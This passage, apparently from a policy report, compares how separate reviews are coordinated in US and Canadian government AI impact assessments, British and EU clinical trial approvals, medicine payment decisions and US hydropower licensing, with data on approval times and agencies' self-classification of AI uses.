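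Its planned remedy connects the two approvals. Staff buying any information technology would fill in a checklist confirming that the AI is in the inventory and has an impact determination, and the chief AI officer or a delegate would approve or refuse the submission. When someone adds AI to a system that already has a security authorisation, the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer would review it under a shared process. That should catch the common problem of a vendor adding a chatbot to software the agency approved years earlier.

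If the loan software runs on a company's cloud, the department will probably also rely on FedRAMP, which began in 2011. The company hires an accredited assessor to test its service, and an agency official reads the results and decides whether to authorise it. Other agencies can reuse the assessment file, but each must still give its own authorisation. Liu's proposal for outside assessors of frontier models also separates the tester from the decision-maker.

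Companies have often waited a year or more for FedRAMP approval. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the scheme, reported that it had cut the wait for its final review from more than a year to about five weeks. In March of that year it launched FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and lets a company apply without an agency sponsor. The new program began with low-risk services, moved on to a pilot for moderate-risk ones that ran into 2026, and gave priority to AI chatbots for federal workers. Faster security approval makes the impact review more important, because a chatbot that keeps patients' data secure can still write false statements in their records.

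### Canada's scored questionnaire

American officials have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a project is high-impact. Canada limits this discretion with a score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. Before using such software, a department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board Secretariat, the government's central management office.

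Some questions add points for risk, for example if a decision's effects are long-lasting or hard to reverse. Others give credit for precautions, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the available credit has its risk score cut by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level of review. The directive as first issued had these consequences:

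| Level | Final score | Peer review | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert or a published specification | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert or a published specification | The department's deputy head, its most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts or a published specification | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

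At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision in each case.

Canada's immigration department published its assessment of a tool that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad. The tool can find a routine applicant eligible without an officer's review, but it can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, for instance on security grounds. The assessment scored the tool between 26% and 50%, which put it at level II. At that level, the department needed a peer review but not the deputy head's approval, and it could let the tool find applicants eligible on its own. If the tool had also refused people, its mistakes would have done more harm and its score would presumably have been higher.

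The credit for precautions can move a project near a boundary down a level. A project with a risk score of 58% belongs at level III, but a 15% cut lowers the score to 49.3%, which is level II. The department then no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human decision in each case. This is reasonable if the precautions work, but the department itself reports whether it has taken them.

Canadian compliance also looks incomplete. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. At the time, departments had published fewer than 30 assessments. Most of the missing assessments may not have been required, because many of the tools don't make or support decisions about individuals and some predate the directive. But without assessments, outsiders can't easily tell which tools needed one.

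### Judging one's own project

The obvious objection to both systems is that an agency will find its own project acceptable. The American inventories show how agencies decide whether a project needs the full review. They don't show how often officials then refuse approval, because they list uses rather than refusals.

Agencies decided that 110 AI uses OMB presumes to be high-impact were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one exemption for every four uses they classed as high-impact, so about a fifth are never reviewed as high-impact uses. If harmful uses are exempted as often as others, a review that would catch 80% of them catches only about 64%.

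Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, and neither had been deployed. The VA classed 59% of its uses that way. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* identified several HHS uses that had a risk label in 2024 but not in 2025. One extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. Another was described in 2024 as recommending which reports about children's safety staff should read first, but a very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking forms for completeness. The lower label may be fair if the department removed the recommendations, but if it only rewrote the description, the children have lost a safeguard.

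Homeland Security's border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers in July without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had already filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with a risk label in 2024 still had one in 2025, which is evidence against widespread evasion. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded eight. In more than half of the downgrades, they argued that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision.

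That test is the weak point, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that she found it extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler's version would be harder to evade, but it would also require full reviews of many harmless search tools.

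The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tried to clarify in August 2026 when AI used in hiring counts as high-impact. Under its memo, AI that summarises a candidate's application is generally not high-impact if the official reads the underlying record and decides on that basis. It is high-impact if the official just approves the AI's output, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. The distinction is sensible in principle, but the label depends on how carefully busy officials read, and OPM urges agencies in the same memo to use AI to help cut the average time to hire to 80 days. An agency would need to check a sample of decisions to know whether its use of AI was high-impact.

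The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes, as high-impact and applied the full set of safeguards. It mistakenly did not do the same for two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, though staff used them for similar work. In *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA's inspector general examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA leaders had compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot composes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

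The VA also had no good way to find out whether this had hurt anyone. Its patient-safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in it. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could identify which records a chatbot had helped to write. The AI teams had rolled out the chatbots without coordinating with the department's patient-safety centre, whose staff were best placed to spot the danger.

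Self-judgement at the VA therefore failed before review began, because the label kept the chatbots from reaching a reviewer at all. A scored questionnaire like Canada's, with questions about effects on health, might have helped if completed before anyone settled on the search-engine comparison, but only if somebody had recognised that a general chatbot needed one. The inspector general recognised the need and was independent enough to say so. The VA has since agreed to consider the scribe's safeguards for the chatbots and to include AI in its safety reporting. Staff already use the chatbots, and the VA plans to finish this work by April 2027, fifteen months after the inspectors' first warning.

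## Safety, ethics and value reviews of medicines

An American agency can approve its own AI project, but a company that wants to test a new medicine on people usually needs permission from two outside bodies. A medicines regulator reviews the science, including the drug's known risks, how the company makes it, and whether the trial can answer its question. An ethics committee considers whether it is fair to ask people to take part, and whether the consent form accurately describes what they are agreeing to. If the medicine works, the company then needs approval to sell it. In many countries, a public body then judges whether the medicine is worth paying for.

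Several governments have tried to coordinate these reviews. They have also published approval times for years, so there is far better data for medicines than for AI, though almost all of it measures speed.

### Britain's combined review

Britain's regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Health Research Authority (HRA) appoints the ethics committees in England and works with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on a common service. Under the older system, a company applied separately to the MHRA and an ethics committee. The MHRA had 30 days to object and the ethics committee had 60 days to give an opinion, as *Review of new regulations for the conduct of clinical trials* explains. The two could ask for conflicting changes.

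Since January 2022, new trials of medicines have gone through *combined review*. HRA's *The approvals process for applications* sets out the steps that have applied since 28 April 2026:

1. The sponsor, which is the organisation responsible for the trial, submits one application. Staff confirm within seven days whether it is complete.
2. The MHRA and an ethics committee review it at the same time, and both must finish within 30 days.
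3. If either has questions, the sponsor gets one consolidated list and has 60 days to reply.
4. Once the sponsor has answered everything, the reviewers have 10 days to give an outcome.

Outside expert advice can add up to 90 days to the first review. The committee emails its own questions as soon as they are ready, but the sponsor can't answer until the full list arrives. A sponsor can appeal against a refusal within 28 days.

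What the HRA calls a single decision combines two judgements. *Increasing the Speed and Efficiency of Clinical Research* (Panico, 2019) describes the process used in the pilot. The MHRA's medical assessor uploaded a draft report by day 14, and the ethics committee's input was added by day 21. The HRA uploaded a separate assessment and the committee's opinion by day 28. If there were questions, the two sides had until day 58 to agree their position on the answers, and MHRA staff had until day 60 to email the sponsor two decision letters. Combining the reviews kept the rule that both sides must agree, so either could still stop the trial.

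It may have made the reviewers less independent, though. A committee member who reads a doctor's confident draft on day 15 is probably less likely to question the science, but can also correct a mistake before it reaches the sponsor.

Panico, an assessor at the MHRA, called the pilot "resource-heavy". Ethics committees were used to talking with sponsors and had to learn to write short, formal questions. The MHRA also had to wait while committees wrote up and signed off their minutes.

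### Approval times since 2018

The pilot began in 2018. The HRA's *The Combined Ways of Working pilot* (2019) reported an average of 42 days from submission to authorisation in the first year. The MHRA's *One Hundred Clinical Trial Applications Authorised under the Combined Ways of Working* (2020) gave an average of 54 days, against 91 for ethics review outside the pilot. In October 2025, the UK government's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* announced a fall from 91 days to 41, but didn't say which period the 91 came from. The same figure appears in the 2020 post, which suggests that ministers were comparing 2025 with the old separate system and leaving out a period of slower approvals in between.

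| Period | What the figure covers | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the pilot, reported in 2020 | Average for ethics review, end to end | 91 |
| Pilot, first year | Average from submission to authorisation | 42 |
| Pilot, to March 2020 | Average for the combined decision | 54 |
| 2022 | Median for the ethics committees' part | 37 |
| July 2023 | Average for the MHRA's first review of patient trials | 119 |
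| 2025 | Median for the ethics committees' part | 29 |
| Reported October 2025 | Average time to approve a trial | 41 |
| September 2026 | Median for the MHRA's assessment of new trials | 29 |

These figures cover different things, so subtracting one row from another could be misleading. The MHRA acknowledged in 2020 that it had no like-for-like comparison. Companies joined the pilot by prior agreement, and those that volunteer for a new procedure may well submit better-prepared applications. The average also rose as the pilot grew.

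Some of the time saved came from giving applicants less time to reply. The pilot cut their time for answering ethics questions to 14 days, according to HRA's *How the combined ways of working pilot is already making an impact*. This could have shortened approvals even if the two reviews had stayed separate. The 2026 rules give sponsors 60 days, so total times could now rise even if reviewers work just as fast. HRA's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* explains that the current targets exclude the sponsor's reply time, so such a rise wouldn't show up in them.

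Still, applicants clearly like the procedure. All 25 participants at a workshop in 2019 preferred it to applying twice.

### The backlog of 2023

The MHRA took longer to respond to applications for early trials in 2022, the year combined review became compulsory. *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* reports a survey of British units that run these trials. These units were used to a first response within 15 days, but two-thirds of them said half of their 2022 applications had waited 30 days.

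By July 2023, the MHRA took an average of 119 days to complete its first review of a patient trial and about 50 days for a trial in healthy volunteers, according to its *Performance Metrics*. The agency received 74 new applications that month and assessed 38. That summer, MHRA's *FOI 23/343* (2023), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, reported that 311 applications were waiting. The longest review that year had taken 237 days.

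The ethics committees kept up, and HRA's *Combined Review* (2026) shows their median time falling steadily from 37 days in 2022 to 29 in 2025. But a sponsor needs both decisions, so a committee decision on day 37 did not help the sponsor if the MHRA took until day 119. The committees' figures leave out this wait because, since 2022, their time has been counted only until the committee decides, rather than until the applicant hears the outcome, as it was before.

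The government-commissioned review *Commercial clinical trials in the UK* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) credited combined review with halving approval times but warned that the backlog risked "negating any progress". It attributed the backlog to cuts to regulators and reported that one large drug company had delayed enrolment in 13 trials. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government attributed the backlog mainly to the loss of experienced staff.

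Combined review may have contributed a little, given how much work Panico thought it took. But the MHRA recovered without abandoning combined review, so staffing is the better explanation. The agency assessed 320 new trials in August 2023, according to its *Performance Metrics* for the following month. It has met its legal deadlines for nearly all new applications since September 2023.

The UK government's *Full government response to the Lord O'Shaughnessy review into commercial clinical trials* lists several other changes from the same period: £3 million for the HRA, £10 million over two years for the MHRA, lighter reviews for less risky trials, and a 14-day notification route. The MHRA has since added AI tools that help assessors search documents. Applications rose by almost 10% in 2025, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical trial applications increased by almost 10% in 2025,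 MHRA data show*, so a fall in applications can't explain the recent speed.

Judging by the pilot's figures, combining the reviews saved at most 49 days (91 − 42). In the worst month of the backlog, the MHRA's first review ran 89 days over its 30-day limit. Having enough assessors therefore seems to matter more than how the two reviews are coordinated.

American companies have some protection from this kind of delay. O'Shaughnessy noted that a sponsor there can start a trial 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if the agency has not replied. The sponsor still needs an ethics board's approval. But if Britain had had such a rule in July 2023, a typical trial there would have started about three months before the MHRA finished checking it.

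### Faster, but better?

The MHRA handled 97% of applications on time in September 2026, despite a fault in its application system over the summer (MHRA, 2026). But patients only benefit once a trial opens, and after approval hospitals still have to agree contracts and costs. The UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* shows that every combined review finished on time in March 2026, while only 49% of studies in October 2025 had opened within 60 days of approval. The average set-up time for a commercial trial fell from 169 days to 122 in a year, according to the UK government's *Government drives forward its 150 day clinical trial target* (2026), though £137 million of investment in wider reforms contributed to the fall.

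The October 2025 announcement also said that the reforms protected patients. It cited a study by the MHRA and the University of Liverpool of more than 4,600 applications. The study's lead author was an MHRA deputy director. The results given in the announcement were about deadlines, with 99% of new trials getting an answer within 30 days. They don't show whether the MHRA let through more trials that were dangerous or refused fewer that were sound. It is fair to ask, because the agency assessed over eight times as many new trials in August 2023 as in July.

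One way to measure the quality of decisions is to send the same application to many reviewers and compare their answers. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* describes such an exercise, using an application for a trial in newborn babies. Of the 88 British committees invited, 61 declined to take part. Repeating the exercise with separate and combined reviews would be much more informative about quality than another set of averages, if enough committees agreed to join.

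### One scientific review and many ethical ones

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, has to coordinate countries as well as reviewers. A sponsor submits one application through an online portal. *ATMPs in oncology* describes how reviewers assess it in two parts. Part I covers the science, and one country leads the assessment with contributions from the others where the trial will run. Part II covers ethical and local matters, such as consent forms and the suitability of hospitals, and each country assesses these alone.

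A trial in ten countries therefore has one scientific assessment and ten national ones. If each country finishes Part II on time in 95% of trials, independently of the others, all ten will be on time in about 60% of trials (0.95¹⁰). The sponsor can start in the countries that have finished, but a trial that needs patients from all ten has to wait for the slowest.

The results so far have been disappointing. In the first quarter of 2026, the median time from submission to decision was 118 days, and sponsors submitted 208 new trials a month, according to RAPS's *EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals*. Monthly submissions have barely risen from their average over the previous few years, which was about 200, including around 80 for multinational trials, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Countries authorised 252 multinational trials in that quarter, which the EMA counted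 as 19 above the historical average.

The EMA also reported that 40.5% of trials were recruiting patients within 200 days of applying, and listed this as early progress towards a target of 66%. But the EMA and its partners had put the share at 50% when they set that target. This looks like a decline, although the two figures may cover different groups of trials.

It's hard to tell how much of this the Regulation caused. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* described the early years as a transition in which sponsors were still learning the rules. *Tracking a decade of phase I clinical trials in Italy* found that phase I trials increased in 2020 and 2021, then declined in the three years after the Regulation took effect. But the pandemic had just ended, and *A decade of clinical trials in Italy (2016–2025)* shows that some applications still went through the old rules until 30 January 2023. *How Regulation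 536/2014 Is Changing Academic Research with Therapeutic Radiopharmaceuticals* reports that the rate at which one Italian cancer centre started its own treatment trials with radioactive drugs halved, but also that two such drugs had come on the market and companies were running more trials themselves.

In Science|Business' *First part of the long-awaited Biotech Act*, Olivér Várhelyi, the EU's health commissioner, compared European approvals, which take well over 100 days, with British ones, which take roughly 60. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because a British approval covers only one country.

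### What reviewers ask about

de Jong, van Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations raised during the regulatory and ethics review of platform clinical trials*, looked at what regulators and ethics committees in the EU and Britain wrote to the sponsors of five trials in infectious diseases. They counted 1,218 comments. About 55% concerned the application itself, such as missing documents, formatting and unclear wording. Another 21% were about informed consent, and only 6% were about the trial's methods.

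Five trials run through the same research network are a small sample, and some of the comments on paperwork will have exposed real problems. But if half of the correspondence is about documents, a common form and a single list of questions can save a lot of time without affecting anyone's judgement.

Even with a common form, reviewers can disagree about what they are reviewing. One of the trials, which tested treatments for a bloodstream infection, included a registry that only observed patients. Dutch and Swedish assessors reviewed the registry with the rest of the trial, but German assessors decided that it fell outside the Regulation, so the sponsor had to submit it separately to local ethics committees.

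In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would coordinate ethical reviews more closely. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) reports that the time limit for approving multinational trials would fall from about 106 days to 75. According to LexBlog, the Act would also impose common templates because national requirements for Part II vary a lot. IQVIA's *The EU Biotech Act Part 2* (2026) explains that the lead country's ethics committee would consolidate the views of the others. Other countries could still raise further points where necessary, for instance because of their own laws.

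Regulators and ethics bodies are already trying a faster timetable under the existing rules. Their FAST-EU pilot began in January 2026 and aims for decisions from every country within 70 days, including the time sponsors take to reply, according to Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026). Its results will need the same caution as the British pilot's because sponsors choose whether to enter. A stricter deadline also doesn't help a country that has too few reviewers.

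### Deciding whether to pay

A regulator approves a medicine for sale if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A public insurer or health service asks whether the medicine works better than the treatments patients already get, and whether the difference is worth the price. A safe, effective drug can fail this second review. Like a societal-impact review, the payer's review depends on where people will use the product. The same drug may be worth its price in a country where the existing treatment is poor but not in one where it is good.

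The United States, Australia and the EU have each tried to overlap the two reviews.

| | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the product | FDA | Therapeutic Goods Administration | European Commission, on the EMA's advice |
| Who decides on payment | Medicare | Health minister, who needs a positive recommendation from an advisory committee | Each country |
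| What the reviewers share | Early advice on evidence, and timing | Timing and the regulator's evaluation | One clinical assessment for all countries |
| Is it optional for companies? | Yes | Yes | No |

The American programme started as a pilot in 2011 and became permanent in 2016. It covers medical devices, including diagnostic tests, but not drugs. Before its main trial, a company can meet the FDA and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, and design one study that gives both agencies the evidence they need. Medicare then begins its own review while the FDA is still working. Each agency applies its own legal standard and can decide against the device.

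Only two products completed the process in its first decade. The FDA approved Cologuard, a stool test for bowel cancer, on 11 August 2014. Medicare proposed to cover it the same day and made its final coverage decision 59 days later. FoundationOne CDx, a genetic test for tumours, received FDA approval and a Medicare coverage proposal on 30 November 2017, and final coverage 106 days later. A national coverage decision normally takes about nine months, so coverage would have come much later if Medicare had started its review after FDA approval. But both tests had strong evidence and their makers chose to enter the process, so these cases can't show how it would work for an average product. They also don't show whether it improved the agencies' decisions.

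Companies have good reasons to stay out of parallel review, which offers an earlier national coverage decision that they may not want. Many new devices fit under existing payment arrangements and don't need a national decision. For other devices, a company can often seek coverage from Medicare's regional contractors one at a time. If one refuses, the company can still try the others, whereas a national refusal closes the whole Medicare market at once.

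Companies that want their medicine on Australia's national list of subsidised drugs must go through a value review. Since 2011, they have been able to apply for subsidy while the safety regulator is still evaluating the medicine, and they routinely do. The committee that advises on subsidies gets the regulator's evaluation before it gives advice, and the minister can't list the medicine until it has safety approval. Because the committee meets only a few times a year, a company that applied later could lose months waiting for a meeting.

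Even so, the industry association Medicines Australia has put the average gap between safety approval and subsidy at 466 days. The association has an interest in making the wait look bad, and the average includes companies that applied late. But much of the delay comes from disagreement about price. When the committee thinks a medicine costs too much, the company has to come back with a lower price or better evidence, and overlapping the reviews at the start does not prevent that.

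Since 12 January 2025, the EU has required experts from national assessment bodies to prepare a *joint clinical assessment* of each new cancer medicine and advanced therapy while the EMA reviews it. The requirement will extend to medicines for rare diseases in 2028 and all other new medicines in 2030. The experts compare the medicine with existing treatments and should finish within 30 days of its approval. They don't judge whether it is worth buying. Each country must consider their report but makes that decision itself and sets its own price.

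This removes repeated work, since a company no longer has to submit the same clinical evidence to every country. It may not bring medicines to patients much sooner, because price negotiations still come afterwards. The scheme also covers few medicines so far, and its effect will be hard to separate from that of changes in national pricing rules. Germany shortens the wait by having insurers pay for most new medicines from launch, while officials are still assessing the added benefit and before they negotiate a lasting price. The insurers therefore risk overpaying for a drug that turns out to be no better than existing treatments.

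### Shared papers, separate verdicts

In all of these schemes, reviewers share some combination of forms, evidence and deadlines, but each reaches its own verdict. This works best when the reviewers can judge the same finished documents, as the MHRA and an ethics committee can when they review a trial plan. It works less well when one verdict changes what the other reviewer has to assess.

Suppose a company seeks approval for a drug that costs £20,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds an average of half a year of healthy life. That is £40,000 per healthy year, so a health service with a limit of £30,000 would refuse the drug. Late in the process, the safety regulator restricts it to the sickest patients, who gain 0.8 years on average. The cost falls to £25,000 per healthy year, and the health service should now accept the drug. It has to redo its calculations, much as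 the school chatbot's impact reviewers would have to start again if safety testing changed the product. Early warning of the restriction would save some of this work, which is the best argument for letting the regulator and the health service talk before either has finished its review.

Sharing evidence also has a drawback. If the company's only trial measured whether tumours shrank, neither the regulator nor the payer can tell how much longer patients live, and a joint timetable only means they make their uncertain decisions closer in time. Early joint advice can help because it lets the payer ask for survival data before the trial begins.

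The British timetable would be harder to copy for the homework chatbot, because much of the evidence about pupils appears only once they use it. Germany's approach to new medicines is a closer model, since it allows use to begin while a second review continues. However, that approach depends on someone being able to change the terms afterwards.

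## Environmental review in hydropower licensing

Unlike a British drug trial, which the drug regulator and an ethics committee each decide on separately, an American hydropower dam gets a single licensing decision, into which several agencies can write conditions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses dams that the federal government doesn't own. It oversees more than 1,600 projects with over half of US hydropower capacity, according to *Written Testimony of Terry L. Turpin* (Turpin, 2026), a statement to the Senate by the head of FERC's energy projects office.

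A licence lasts 30 to 50 years, after which the owner has to apply for a new one. About 90% of the 187 applications now before the Commission are for this *relicensing*. The applicant carries out most of the studies of fish, water and recreation. The Commission's staff write the environmental review, and its engineers check that the dam is safe. The Commission also makes the final decision, but it shares its power over environmental questions with other bodies to varying degrees.

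| Who | What they provide | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| Historic preservation officials | Comments on historic sites | Consider them |
| Fish and wildlife agencies | Recommendations for protecting fish and wildlife | Follow them unless they conflict with its legal duties |
| Federal wildlife agencies, for endangered species | An opinion on whether the project would jeopardise a species | Make sure that it doesn't |
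| Managers of federal land, such as national forests | Conditions for dams on that land | Include them |
| Interior and Commerce departments | Requirements for fish passages | Include them |
| State water-quality authority | A certificate, often with conditions | Include every condition, and refuse the licence if the state refuses the certificate |
| Coastal state, for dams that affect its coast | Agreement that the dam fits its coastal programme | Refuse the licence without it |

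### The traditional and integrated processes

Under the *traditional process*, the applicant consults the agencies and tribes, then designs its own studies. The Commission's staff only give guidance at this stage. If an agency thinks a study is inadequate, it can ask for the Commission's opinion, which is only advisory. The staff become fully involved once the application arrives, and only then hold meetings on what the environmental review should cover. Anyone taking part can then ask for more information, which can cause long delays. If somebody asks in June for a study of a spring fish migration, the applicant has to wait until the next spring to do it.

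The Commission created the *integrated process* in 2003 to prevent such late surprises, and made it the default in July 2005. FERC's *Matrix Comparing Three Licensing Processes* compares it with the other two. Commission staff join when the applicant gives notice that it intends to apply, which for a relicence is at least five years before the old licence expires. They start planning the environmental review immediately, while the applicant works out a study plan with the agencies, tribes and other groups, which the Commission then approves. An agency that can impose conditions may take a dispute about the studies to a three-member panel, and the Commission's ruling afterwards binds the applicant. Everyone, including the Commission, works to fixed deadlines, and nobody can ask for additional information after the application goes in.

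There is also an *alternative process*, in which the participants agree on their own schedule before the application. Applicants need the Commission's permission to use either non-default process.

In 2010 the Commission arranged 95 interviews with people from 30 projects that had used the integrated process. The interviewees generally liked the early start, according to FERC's *Integrated Licensing Process Effectiveness Evaluation Feedback 2010* (2011). But the deadlines were hard on agencies and local groups with few staff, some of whom first saw study results when the applicant filed them. Some campaigners said participants treated the fight over the study plan as a proxy for the fight over the whole licence, which made them adversaries early on. That seems a likely result of deciding first what evidence to collect, because everyone can guess which studies will lead to expensive conditions.

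### Licensing times

The best figures come from a study by two national laboratories, *An Examination of the Hydropower Licensing and Federal Authorization Process* (2021). Levine, Pracheil and colleagues drew a random sample from the 296 licences the Commission had issued since October 2005 and kept 107 conventional projects, 98 of which had a recorded starting date. The table gives the average number of years from the applicant's first formal notice to the licence, with the number of projects in brackets.

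| Process | Original licences | Relicences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 5.2 (29) | 8.5 (32) | 6.8 (61) |
| Integrated | 6.2 (4) | 5.9 (22) | 6.0 (26) |
| Alternative | 3.6 (3) | 7.8 (8) | 6.7 (11) |

The difference in total time between the processes was not statistically significant. The integrated process was more predictable, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years against 3.8 for the traditional one. It was also significantly faster after the application was filed, at 2.6 years against 4.2, but this comparison overstates its advantage because the integrated process moves work to the period before the application. Subtracting those figures from the totals suggests that integrated cases spent roughly 3.4 years on that earlier period and traditional cases about 2.6, which offsets about half of the 1.6 years saved later.

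By contrast, the Commission's own data, which cover different projects, are weak evidence that the integrated process is slow. Its 2017 report to Congress, which Levine and colleagues summarise, looked at 83 original licences and exemptions (a simpler form of permission) from 2003 to 2016. The median time from first notice to licence was 3.34 years, but the summary doesn't break this down by process. It does show that 27% of the projects took two years or less and that none of these used the integrated process. The evidence is weak because only seven of the 83 projects used that process. If each had a 27% chance of finishing within two years, all seven would take longer about 11% of the time (0.73⁷).

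### Did applicants' choices cause the difference?

Turpin describes the traditional process as best for simpler or less controversial projects and the integrated process as suited to harder cases. *The FERC Licensing Process*, a guide from the Hydropower Reform Coalition, a group of river campaigners, likewise says that smaller and less complex projects often use the traditional process. Because it tends to get easier projects, the traditional process should look faster than it is.

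The laboratories' sample shows part of this effect. Nearly half of the traditional cases were original licences, compared with only four of the 26 integrated cases. Original licences tend to be quick because developers now mostly add turbines to existing dams and canals. With the same mix as the integrated cases, the traditional cases would have averaged about 8.0 years instead of 6.8, and the integrated process would have been two years faster instead of less than one.

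Other choices could exaggerate the benefit of the integrated process. The owner of an existing dam can usually keep running it while the application is pending. Levine and colleagues mention the suggestion that some owners benefit from delay because it postpones costly new requirements. An owner in no hurry would have little reason to prefer a process with many deadlines.

The sample has a more serious bias, unrelated to choice, because it contains only finished cases and the integrated process was new. A traditional case that began in 1996 and took 19.5 years could be in the sample, but no integrated case was that old when the study came out. Three integrated cases from the Commission's 2010 interviews, McCloud-Pit, DeSabla-Centerville and Merced River, all in California, still had no licence in February 2020. Adding them would raise the integrated average and make the process look less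 predictable.

The integrated process therefore probably saves time on relicensing, but less than the 2.6 years in the table. Applicants who used it reported higher average costs than those who used the traditional process, perhaps because their projects were harder. The laboratories did not test whether licences that took longer to issue protected rivers better.

### Waiting for other agencies

The integrated process can't fix delays in other agencies' approvals. At DeSabla-Centerville, the Commission finished its environmental review in July 2009, but more than ten years later the project was still waiting for an opinion on endangered species. Turpin told the Senate that the timing of other agencies' approvals is "generally outside of the Commission's control".

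State water certificates have often delayed licensing. In 2001 the Commission reported that 73 of 129 pending licence cases were stuck, 71% of them because of water certification. By law, a state has up to one year to decide on a certificate. In the laboratories' sample, 78 of the 107 projects got a certificate or a waiver within 400 days, but 17 took 800 days or more. At the Waterbury dam in Vermont, the certificate took 15.3 years of the 19.5-year total, while the environmental assessment took 2.9 years.

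States could take so long because applicants often withdrew their requests shortly before the one-year deadline and refiled them, which reset the deadline. A federal appeals court later rejected that practice in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC*. All the projects in the sample predate the ruling, so such delays may now be less common.

The agencies blame applicants for many of the delays. State water authorities often complain that applications are incomplete, and the federal wildlife agencies won't start formal consultation until they have all the information they need. Missing information added an average of 123 days at the Fish and Wildlife Service and 316 days at the fisheries service, although the second figure comes from only 14 cases. Applicants and agencies also disagree about what counts as complete.

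The reviews also depend on each other. The wildlife agencies generally want to know the conditions in the state's water certificate before they begin, because water flow affects the fish. A late certificate can therefore delay the species opinion, and campaigners told the Commission in 2010 that reviews meant to run in parallel could end up running one after another. A timetable for one agency helps only a little when another agency has to act next.

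### What the 1986 law changed

The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 required the Commission to give "equal consideration" to power and to other values, including fish, wildlife, recreation and environmental quality. It also gave fish and wildlife agencies a formal right to recommend licence conditions.

*Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined how the Commission treated 933 recommendations from these agencies on 72 projects that it relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The study modelled each decision in two stages and estimated separately what changed with the new law and with the arrival of the Clinton administration. The law substantially altered the decisions, while the change of administration had a mixed effect. This is fairly good evidence that the Commission wasn't simply following the political mood, but public attitudes to rivers were also changing over those years,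 and their effect is harder to separate from the law's.

Kosnik's larger study, *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, reached a compatible result. It used nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences on the Commission's decisions.

It is harder to say which part of the 1986 law made it effective. The duty to give fish equal consideration might have achieved little if nobody had pressed the Commission to follow it. In *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, a study of the same change in the law, Freeman and J. R. DeShazo (2005) treat the other agencies as lobbyists within government. The comparison fits well because the wildlife agencies have biologists, a mission of their own and a reason to read every application, whereas a member of Congress who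 voted for equal consideration will rarely notice how the Commission treats one dam. But the law introduced the duty and the agencies' new role together, so comparing licences from before and after 1986 can't easily separate their effects.

### Considering findings and accepting conditions

When the Commission only has to consider a finding, it can weigh that finding against other considerations. For example, it may conclude that a fish passage would help some trout but isn't worth the lost electricity. The Commission can't make that judgement if another agency has the right to impose conditions.

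Suppose a dam earns its owner $10 million a year. The state wants more water to bypass the turbines, which would cost $3 million a year. The Commerce Department wants a fish passage and the Forest Service wants changes to the reservoir, each of which would cost $4 million a year. The owner could afford any two of these conditions, but all three would cost $11 million. If the agencies could only advise, the Commission could choose the two conditions that did the most good. If all three agencies can impose their conditions, the Commission can't drop any, and the owner may give up the project. Each agency may have made a sensible decision about its own subject, but no one is responsible for the total cost.

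The opposite danger is that a body whose main business is electric power will consider every recommendation carefully and reject most of them. Letting an agency impose binding conditions prevents this. It also gives the agency influence long before the final decision, because an applicant who knows that the Forest Service can impose terms has good reason to negotiate early. The integrated process increases that influence by letting only agencies with this authority bring formal disputes over studies.

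*The Decline of the Hydropower Czar and the Rise of Agency Pluralism*, a law review article, traces how the courts interpreted the provisions on federal land, fish passages and water quality. In a study of the industry from 1978 to 2014, Grandy and Hiatt found that state agencies' power to restrict federal approvals led to significant variation between states.

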